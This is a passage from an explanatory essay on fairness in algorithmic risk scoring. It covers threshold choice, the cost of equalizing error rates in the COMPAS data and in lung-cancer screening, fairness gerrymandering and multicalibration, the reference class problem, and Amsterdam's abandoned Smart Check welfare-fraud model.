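| Flagged in A and B | 100% and 100% | 50% and 20% | 0% and 0% |
| False positive rates | 100% and 100% | 20% and 5.9% | 0% and 0% |
| False negative rates | 0% and 0% | 20% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| Total mistakes | 1,180 false positives | 140 false positives, 260 false negatives | 820 false negatives |

The scores are the same under all three policies. A hospital might choose the first policy if a flag means a phone call from a nurse, and a court might choose the last if a flag means years in jail. Only the middle policy produces gaps in selection rates and error rates, because the other two ignore the scores and treat everyone alike.

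Correct decisions can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that jail harms a defendant even if that person would have committed a crime. The net harm of releasing such a person is the harm of the crime minus the harm of detention, so the formula reduces to the harm of detention divided by the harm of the crime. If the crime does twice as much harm as detention, the threshold is 50%. A court that ignored the harm of detaining people who would have offended would instead calculate 1/(1 + 2) and get 33%.

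The threshold also depends on whose losses count. For a lender, a false positive is a loan that ends in default, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid, which loses the lender the profit on that loan. The hypothetical lender in Hardt and colleagues' paper breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of repaying, so it must lose about 4.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. That ratio leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, so the best threshold for the lender may not be the best one for society.

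### Thresholds set by capacity

Many institutions have a fixed number of places and give them to the people with the highest scores. The number of places therefore determines the threshold, and the institutions never compare the harm of false positives with the harm of false negatives.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that fixing the share of defendants to detain leads to the same rules as weighing crime against detention. For every weight given to detention, there is a share for which the rule that prevents the most crime is also the rule that best balances crime against detention. The lowest risk among those detained equals the threshold that the weight would give. A capacity limit therefore implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error, even if nobody chose it. If the lowest-risk patient admitted to a care program has a 40% chance of needing care, the hospital is acting as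 if a missed case were 1.5 times as bad as a wasted place.

When places are limited, giving one person a place means refusing someone else. Coots and colleagues separate medical algorithms by whether they involve this kind of tradeoff. Scanning one patient for lung cancer does not prevent another from being scanned, but giving a patient a place in a care program may deny it to another who needed it.

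Suppose the program for A and B has only 350 places for the 700 people who score 0.8. A lottery would give about 250 places to A and 100 to B. The hospital could instead admit all 200 high scorers in B and 150 of the 500 in A. Either way, about 280 places go to people who need care, so the hospital has no reason based on the scores to prefer either plan.

### The case for one threshold

If a mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects, the formula gives the same threshold for every group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) calls this single-threshold fairness, where a decision depends only on whether a person's probability of having the trait exceeds a fixed number.

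The rule is attractive because it treats equally risky people identically and because no other rule using the same scores prevents more crime with the same number of detentions. Detaining someone reduces expected crime by that person's risk, so replacing a less risky detainee with a riskier one always reduces it further.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that using the same threshold for everyone can be best for each group considered separately. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so detaining a dangerous person mostly benefits that person's own community. A more lenient threshold for one group would spare some of its members from jail but expose other members to more crime.

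Requiring equal selection rates usually means setting different thresholds for different groups. The best way to detain 30% of each group is to detain the riskiest 30% of each, and that threshold is higher in a group with a larger share of high-risk people.

Equal false positive rates have the same effect for a less obvious reason. Suppose a court detains ten people in one group whose risk is 10%, while releasing many in that group whose risk is 80%. If it releases the ten, it frees nine people who would not have reoffended. It can then detain 45 of the people at 80%, nine of whom would not have reoffended, without changing the group's false positive rate. It now prevents 36 crimes instead of one. The court can keep improving its decisions this way until everyone it detains in the group is riskier than everyone it releases, which means that it is using a threshold. Because the groups' risks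 are distributed differently, the thresholds that give equal false positive rates generally differ as well. (When scores take only a few values, as in A and B, the court may also need a lottery.)

### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what such requirements would cost using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race, and detained 30% of defendants, the share with COMPAS violence scores of 5 or above. They then compared the best rule under each requirement with a single threshold:

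| Requirement | Detainees a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal selection rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, equal selection rates would mean jailing 51 people who would go free under a single threshold, and releasing 51 riskier people in their place.

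The single threshold also has a drawback, since it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates come from one county and measure crime by arrests. The study selected defendants much as ProPublica did, so its sample probably contains too many reoffenders, the flaw that Barenstein found in ProPublica's file. This could change the percentages, but if the risk estimates are accurate, a single threshold would still prevent as many arrests for violent crime as possible for a given number of detainees.

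It is easier to see in medical screening who is harmed by equalizing rates. Coots and colleagues examined estimated lung cancer risks among participants in a large American screening trial. The recommended threshold for a scan is a 2% risk, which they treat as the point where the expected benefits equal the drawbacks. Under the formula, a missed cancer is then 49 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

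| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened at a 2% threshold | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| False negative rate at a 2% threshold | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Threshold that screens 62% of each group | 2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Threshold for false negative rates near 15% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

With equal screening rates, Black people with risks between 2% and 2.6% would lose a scan they could expect to benefit from. Hispanic and Asian people with risks between 1.2% and 2% would get scans likely to do them more harm than good. Only white people would keep the threshold that is best for them, because the other groups must match their screening rate.

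### Why one threshold gives different error rates

A threshold determines what happens to borderline cases, but error rates average over everyone above or below it. These rates therefore depend on how risk is spread across the whole group, even when two groups have equal base rates, as in Hedden's rooms.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom have the trait. In the first group, half the people score 0.1 and half score 0.5. In the second, half score 0.25 and half score 0.35. The scores are calibrated in both groups.

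| Threshold | False positive rate, first group | False positive rate, second group | False negative rate, first group | False negative rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 46% | 17% | 42% |

Lowering the threshold for both groups from 0.4 to 0.3 reverses which group has the higher false positive rate.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates include people far from the margin, not just the close cases. They encountered it when testing for bias in human decisions, such as police searches for contraband. A group's high false positive rate may mean that officers apply a lower threshold to that group, or only that its members' risks are distributed differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that an auditor of an algorithm can look at the threshold directly rather than guess.

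That check can still miss unequal treatment if the system reports bands instead of probabilities. Suppose the "high" band starts at a risk of 40% in one group and 50% in the other, and 60% of the people labeled "high" in each group reoffend. The label looks equally reliable in both groups, but a court that detains everyone labeled "high" will jail a person with a 45% risk in the first group and release an equally risky person in the second.

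A single cut-off on an inaccurate score creates the same problem. Because COMPAS overstates women's risk, a court that detains everyone who scores 7 or higher holds women to a stricter standard than men. To apply one standard of risk, the court would need different cut-offs for men and women, or a score that takes sex into account.

### When costs differ or the records are wrong

The argument for a single threshold assumes that mistakes are equally harmful in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that jailing a Black defendant might do more social harm than jailing a white one, which could justify different thresholds. If preventing a crime does 4 units of good and detention does 1 unit of harm in one group and 1.5 in another, the thresholds are 25% and 37.5%. The harm of detention also varies within groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a defendant who is her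 children's only caregiver.

Separate thresholds can be justified because errors harm some groups more than others, which is a different reason from wanting to equalize error rates. Robert Long, in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), argues that once a group's threshold reflects its members' interests, moving it to equalize false positive rates must increase the total harm from errors. If jailing Black defendants in Broward County does more harm than jailing others, that would justify a higher threshold for them, which would narrow the gap in false positive rates. But the size of the adjustment should be based on an estimate of that harm, and there is no reason to expect it to make the rates equal.

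When people disagree about the costs, using a fairness criterion to settle the matter can lead to worse decisions. In a later version of their paper, written with three more authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel simulated college admissions with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The admissions committee wanted both academic preparation and diversity. They tested five formal criteria, most of them based on what would have happened if an applicant's race or the college's decision had been different. Under each one, the committee could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse by ignoring the criterion. The committee would do better to decide how much preparation it would give up for diversity. This would mean setting a lower threshold for the group it wants to admit more of, so the result does not favor a single threshold either.

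Decisions can also change people's later scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, model a lender whose borrowers' scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. The lender sets each group's threshold by giving some weight to profit and some to fairness. A loan to someone at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average today. If people in the disadvantaged group become better customers after such loans than they would after refusals, a somewhat lower threshold for that group can eventually be better for the lender as well as fairer.

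Valdrighi and colleagues prove this for a version of fairness that aims to help the worse-off group and never lowers either group's acceptance rate. If the rule may also reduce lending to the advantaged group, the result holds only when the gain on one group outweighs the loss on the other. In tests on American credit scores, policies that put little weight on fairness did worse for both sides than fairer ones. But the results depend on how loans change scores, which a lender may not know beforehand. The proof also covers lenders that count only prediction errors. Their gain can come from borrowers becoming worse off, since people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify.

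Finally, a single threshold on a proxy target may correspond to different chances of having the trait that matters in different groups. The same score for a diagnosis meant a greater chance of needing care in group D, where doctors had missed more cases, than in group C. A hospital that wanted to admit everyone with at least a 50% chance of needing care would have to set its threshold at 0.45 in C and 0.30 in D. If it used the same threshold for both, patients in D would have to be more likely to need care than patients in C to be admitted.

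The same could happen to Black defendants if the police are more likely to arrest them for the same conduct. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose violent crime partly for this reason. They cite evidence that the racial makeup of people arrested for violence matches what victims report and what people admit to in surveys. The concern is more serious for minor offenses. Equalizing false positive rates might offset some of the distortion, but only by accident, because the size of the adjustment depends on the distribution of risk, not on how unequal the policing is.

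### Can a developer leave the choice to others?

A company that sells scores can say that its customers choose the thresholds and so make the value judgments. Philosophers of science debated a similar division of labor in the 1950s.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that even scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so to accept or reject one they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Under the threshold formula, if releasing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, a drug should be released only if the probability that it is safe is at least 99.9%.

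Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the veterinarian, but both can use a probability.

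Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and must again judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching probabilities to them.

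Jeffrey's division of labor helps a developer to some extent. The same score can be used to decide whether to send someone a reminder about a court date or keep them in jail, and the developer cannot choose one threshold that suits both decisions. Broward County, not Northpointe, decided how to act on a score.

But Northpointe also labels scores "low," "medium" and "high," which encourages judges to treat the boundaries between labels as thresholds. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate results. A developer could avoid the value judgment in setting these boundaries by reporting only a probability, though the busy users the labels are meant for might find that harder to use.

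A developer who reports only probabilities must still decide when they are accurate enough to sell. An error of one percentage point matters far more to a clinic with a threshold of 2% than to a lender with a threshold of 82%. With a limited budget, the developer must decide which errors to reduce first, which requires some view of how customers will use the scores and whom the mistakes will hurt. The developer has usually also chosen the target variable and the features, and Jeffrey's reply does not cover those choices.

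Rudner thought that scientists could be more objective by stating exactly which value judgments they were making. A court could do the same by publishing the trade-off behind its threshold. A court that detains defendants at a 25% risk of violent crime, for example, would have to say that it is willing to jail four people to prevent one such crime.

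## Choosing which groups to compare

A court that publishes its threshold and the trade-off behind it still has to decide which groups' error rates to check. Most audits divide people by one attribute at a time, for example by sex and then by race. A system can pass each check and still treat some combinations of these groups very differently.

### Equal by sex and by origin, but not by both

Suppose a population of 400 consists of 100 native-born men, 100 foreign-born men, 100 native-born women and 100 foreign-born women. In each subgroup, 50 people have the trait. A system scores everyone either 0.8 or 0.2 and flags the people who score 0.8:

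| | Native-born men | Foreign-born men | Native-born women | Foreign-born women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the trait | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Flagged, without the trait | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 73% | 73% | 89% |

Among people without the trait, the system flags foreign-born men three times as often as foreign-born women. Comparing men with women doesn't reveal this disparity. The system flags half of each group, its false positive and false negative rates are 20% in both, and its scores are calibrated in both. Comparing native-born with foreign-born people gives the same figures. The base rates are equal in each comparison, so the impossibility theorems don't apply, and the scores meet all the group criteria at once.

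*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In the paper's example, a system flags all Black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it flags half of each race and half of each sex.

### Auditing many groups at once

Auditors can also check combinations of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 1,024 groups, so in a town of 10,000 people the average group has about ten members. A system also can't treat every conceivable group equally, because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect system is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. They therefore limit the search to groups that someone can define in advance from a list of protected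 attributes.

Their criterion for false positives also takes account of a group's size. For every group on the list,

(share of the population that is in the group and lacks the trait) × (gap between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

Foreign-born men without the trait make up 12.5% of the population in the example, and their false positive rate is 10 points above the overall 20%. Multiplying their share of the population by that gap gives 0.0125, so the system passes if γ is 0.02 and fails if γ is 0.01. The weighting stops auditors from mistaking chance variation in tiny groups for bias, but it leaves those groups with little protection. If a group's members without the trait made up 1% of the population, the system could flag all of them and still pass at 0.01.

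With this weighting, the amount of data an auditor needs grows with the number of attributes rather than the much larger number of combinations. Finding the worst-treated group is harder. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts an outcome better than chance whenever a given class of rules contains one that does. If a system treats a group unusually, membership in that group helps predict the system's decisions. An auditor can therefore search for such a group by taking the people without the trait and training a model to predict, from their protected attributes alone, which of them the system flagged.

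Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find a badly treated group when one exists, even if groups are defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes, but ordinary machine learning methods often succeed on real data. Once a search has found a group, anyone can verify that it is badly treated, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that no such group exists.

Kearns and colleagues also used the audit to build fairer systems. One program, the Learner, produces a classifier, and another, the Auditor, finds the group with the largest violation. The Learner then produces a new classifier with a penalty for violations like that one, and the process repeats. The finished system chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. If both programs can solve their learning problems, the system's error is close to the lowest that any mixture of such classifiers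 can achieve under the constraint. That error may still be high, since a classifier can always satisfy the constraint by flagging nobody. On a dataset about crime in American communities, a simpler version of the method roughly equalized false positive rates across groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes, and its predictions remained useful.

Methods that consider one attribute at a time do not protect groups defined by a combination of attributes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up experiments from 2019, in which common fairness methods often equalized the groups they targeted but left substantial gaps between combinations of them. Amsterdam later used one of those methods, reweighting the training data.

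### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) does something similar for calibration. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and need not involve race or sex. This rules out some forms of redlining, such as giving everyone in a neighborhood the neighborhood's average score. That score is too low for the creditworthy residents, who count as a group if the bank's data can identify them.

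Designers can start with any scoring system, look for a group in which some score is too high or too low, correct that score for the group and repeat. In the example, the flagged foreign-born men and native-born women make up 27.5% of the population. They score 0.8, although only 73% of them have the trait. Lowering their scores to 0.73 reduces the mean squared error by 0.275 × 0.073², or about 0.0015. Correcting the other scores in the same way brings the error from 0.160 to 0.157.

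Correcting an average error of e in a share μ of the population lowers the mean squared error by μe². Since the mean squared error cannot fall below zero, a score that starts with one of 0.16 needs at most 6,400 corrections if designers correct only errors of at least 5 points in sets containing at least 1% of the population. Because each correction lowers the mean squared error, multicalibration does not reduce accuracy, unlike most ways of equalizing error rates.

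But it does not equalize those rates. After the corrections, flagged people score 0.89 or 0.73 and everyone else scores 0.18 or 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 flags the same 200 people as before, so foreign-born men without the trait are still flagged three times as often as foreign-born women without it.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this. They imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's. But nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do not regard the difference as a sign of discrimination. This argument is weaker for the system in the example, because its designers might find features that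 separate foreign-born men as well as the current ones separate foreign-born women.

Multicalibration also cannot correct biased records, because it relies on those records to make its corrections, and it covers only groups large enough to measure. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out that combinations of groups tend to be small, which makes it hard to verify that a model treats them fairly. If a group includes only 20 people who lack the predicted trait, a measured false positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. An auditor who tests 1,000 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about 50 false alarms.

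Someone still has to choose which groups to compare. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that this choice does not depend on which definition of calibration the designers adopt. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes selecting groups that meet a causal requirement, instead of considering only how efficiently a computer can search them.

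### What a calibrated score means for one person

Hedden and other defenders of calibration often explain its value by saying that a calibrated score means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot guarantee this, because each person belongs to many groups. In her example, eight equally large sets of people all score 8 out of 10, and these shares of them have the predicted outcome:

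| People who score 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, since every row averages 80%. It is not calibrated by sex, because the averages are 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20 who scores 8. Her probability is 80% if a judge thinks of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if the judge thinks of her as a woman, and 70% if the judge considers all three. Judges who use COMPAS face the same difficulty, since its scores are roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

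Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century, and it has no generally accepted solution. Using the narrowest possible group does not work, because a group of people exactly like Emily would contain only Emily. Calibrating the score for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for all of them. One such group is the people who score 0.8 and lack the trait, for whom the correct score is 0.

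Hu adds that solving this problem would make the argument for calibration unnecessary. A judge who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate directly and would not need the assurance that equal scores mean the same thing.

One way to defend calibration is to claim only that equal scores mean the same thing on average across groups. Hu considers this "cold comfort" to the person being scored. Hedden instead defends it by arguing that a miscalibrated score treats people unfairly because of their membership in a particular group. Hu answers that an algorithm usually combines many features, and that we cannot tell from a statistic whether the algorithm treated Emily badly because she is a woman, because she is young or because she is a young woman.

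These objections do not defeat Elzayn and Goldin's narrower claim that, if scores are calibrated within groups, group membership adds no information about the outcome once the score is known. A judge who knows only that Emily scored 8 has no reason to change the estimate after learning that she is white. This removes one incentive to treat defendants differently by race, without requiring anyone to identify Emily's true reference class.

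Even this protection can disappear when the judge has other information about a person. In Hu's table, 70% of Black women and 65% of white women have the outcome, compared with 90% of Black men and 95% of white men. So a judge who knows a person's sex has a reason to consider race, even though the score is calibrated by race. Designers would have to calibrate the score for each combination of race and sex to remove that reason.

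In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) give the best reply to the wider problem. They concede that data cannot determine the right probability for one person, but argue that two models cannot both fit the data well and disagree about a large number of people. Suppose that one model gives 1,000 patients a 30% chance of returning to the hospital and another gives the same patients a 50% chance. Whatever share of them return, at least one model is wrong by 10 percentage points or more. The hospital can correct that model, which makes it more accurate, and then look for other patients on whom the models disagree.

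Roth and Tolbert developed this method with Scott Weinstein in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). They estimate that fewer than 34,000 records could bring two reasonably good models within 5 points of each other for 95% of people, though the estimate leaves out constant factors.

This is a good answer to the worry that scores are arbitrary, because a hospital that finds two conflicting models does not have to pick one at random. But it does not show that 70% is the right number for Emily, and two models can agree because both lack the same important fact. Hu discusses multicalibration and the earlier paper on reconciliation, and objects that more accurate predictions still don't give scores the same meaning for everyone. She leaves open whether calibration has some other justification. Calibration remains a useful test for particular faults, provided that an auditor says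 which groups were tested.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam had to choose which groups to compare when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, presents the results of tests that the city ran for the newsroom. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the background to those tests.

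Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, the year a national scandal came to light in which officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The city's own investigators could demand applicants' bank statements or visit their homes, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

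Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features such as postcodes. The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy," a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

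A 15-member council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The results Lighthouse Reports obtained divide applicants in eight ways: by sex, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, full-time parenthood, part-time parenthood, and whether they were under 30, under 40 or under 50. None of these combines two attributes. The city later said that its own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

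As its measure of fairness, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications did not warrant investigation. The original model failed on both:

| Original model | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
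|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

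To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labeled "investigation-worthy," and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. Each labeled case would count as 1.25 cases if the applicant is Western and 0.83 if not. Cases without the label would count as 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. The labeled share would then be 50% in both groups. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with errors.

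In tests on past applications, reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the city's measure. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the correction might help people with a migration background overall but leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. This problem is called fairness gerrymandering, and testing one attribute at a time could not have ruled it out.

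The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, between June and August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. Pulitzer Center reports that it also wrongly flagged people with children more often. The number of investigations rose, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The project's manager wanted to test it for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social policy for the city, ended the pilot that November.

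### Why the bias changed direction

The impossibility theorems explain part of the pattern in the original model. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of Dutch citizens and 60% of other applicants submitted applications that warranted investigation. Because these base rates differed and the predictions were imperfect, the city could not have equalized false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of flags across the two groups. As with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate, but its flags were more often correct.

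The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap between groups, but better predictions can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorems when it says that reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to increase a gap in some other measure.

The city's measure also conflicts with fewer other fairness measures than the false positive rate does. Suppose the model flagged 35% of each group and was right about 60% of the flagged people in both. The selection rates, the positive predictive values and the false positive shares (14% of each group) would all be equal, despite the different base rates. But among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, the model would still flag 26% of Dutch citizens and 35% of others.

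The theorems don't imply that a bias will reverse between a test and a pilot. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the probability would be closer to one in thirty. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap by citizenship, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

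The live applicants also differed from the people in the training data, whom officials had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications deserved investigation, and the features otherwise worked the same way, a live applicant with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. This would explain why the model flagged too many people, and the city could have corrected it by raising the threshold. A misplaced threshold can also change which group has more false positives, as it did for the two groups with equal base rates in the discussion of infra-marginality.

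Reweighting may also have overcorrected. If nationality was less closely related to the label among live applicants than in the old records, a correction fitted to those records would reverse the bias. But the sex bias also reversed, even though the city did not reweight by sex, so overcorrection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The published results can't separate these causes.

A model that is no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating has failed at its main task, even if it spreads its mistakes evenly. The theorems also don't explain why parents fared worse after the city corrected for nationality. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs between groups unavoidable, but the city corrected only for nationality, and the methods of Kearns and colleagues can apply fairness constraints to many groups at once, usually with some loss of accuracy.

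These figures require some caution. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. It could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its results for the reweighted model differ from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the overall findings are similar.

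After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the model had been in the pilot. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

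## What it means to call a scoring system neutral

Whether Smart Check treated groups more equally than Amsterdam's caseworkers did depends on which measure had to be equal across them. Likewise, someone who calls a scoring system neutral, objective or unbiased may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence. The last column of the table below applies each claim to the system that scores everyone in groups A and B either 0.8 or 0.2 and flags the high scorers, assuming group membership is not one of its features.

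| Claim | Evidence that would verify it | The system for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness: the system does not use group membership | The list of features | True |
| One rule: the same formula and threshold apply to everyone | The formula and the threshold | True |
| Equal reliability: people with the same score have the trait equally often in each group | Outcomes, compared among people with the same score | True |
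| Equal effects: the system benefits and burdens each group alike | Decisions, and usually outcomes, compared between groups | False |
| No value judgment: nobody had to decide what matters more | Proof that the data settled every choice | False |

Northpointe's guide calls COMPAS objective. That is true if it means that the questionnaire does not ask about race and that the company calculates everyone's score in the same way. If it means that the scores are equally reliable for different groups, it is roughly true by race and false by sex. It is false if it means that error rates are equal or that the scores don't depend on the company's choices, since error rates differ by race and Northpointe had to decide what to predict and which scores to label "high."

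Blindness, one rule and equal reliability can all hold at once, as they do for A and B. Whether equal effects can also hold depends on which effect is meant. If it is the share of each group that gets a place, the designers can flag 20% of each group and keep the flags equally reliable by drawing lots among the high scorers in A, but this gives up blindness because they need to know who belongs to A. If the effects are wrongful flags and missed cases, the impossibility theorems limit which of these properties can hold together when base rates differ. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies blindness, one rule and equal effects, but it is useless for finding people with the trait.

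Blindness can also conflict with equal reliability, as it does for women scored by COMPAS.

A developer who claims to apply one rule to everyone says little without specifying what the rule holds constant. "Flag members of A above 0.6 and members of B above 0.4" is also a single rule that covers everybody. The developer could mean that people with the same features get the same decision, or that people with the same risk do. A single cut-off on COMPAS scores meets the first condition but not the second, because men and women with the same score differ in risk.

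### What blindness secures

Blindness guarantees that changing only a person's recorded group leaves the score unchanged. It also prevents a designer from openly setting a different threshold for each group. How much blindness protects people depends on how often members of different groups have the same features. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model covers the extreme case in which members of different groups never have the same features. Blindness then gives no protection, because it doesn't require the system to treat any two people from different groups alike.

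Real features can come close to this extreme even if each is a weak clue. Suppose two groups are the same size and each of several independent facts is true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Someone who knows whether one of these facts is true of a person can guess the person's group correctly 60% of the time. With ten facts the figure is 73%, and with a hundred, 98%. Auditors can check for this by training a model to predict group membership from the system's features. If the model does much better than chance, then whatever the designers left out, the remaining features include proxies.

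Finding a proxy feature does not settle whether using it is wrong. Suppose A and B live in a town with two districts. In A, 800 of the 1,000 people live in the North and 200 in the South, and in B the numbers are reversed. The base rates are still 50% and 32%. A blind system scores people only by district, giving each person the share of all residents there who have the trait. Here are two ways the town could be:

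| | District matters, group does not | Group matters, district does not |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A in the North with the trait | 56% | 50% |
| Members of B in the North with the trait | 56% | 32% |
| Members of A in the South with the trait | 26% | 50% |
| Members of B in the South with the trait | 26% | 32% |
| Score in the North | 0.56 | 0.464 |
| Score in the South | 0.26 | 0.356 |

District is an equally strong proxy for group in both versions. In the first, district also predicts the trait among members of the same group, and the scores are calibrated in both groups. In the second, district predicts the trait only because it indicates who probably belongs to A. When a member of B moves from South to North, her score rises from 0.356 to 0.464, although her chance of having the trait has not changed. If flagged people are jailed, she has good reason to say that the system is treating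 her as a member of A.

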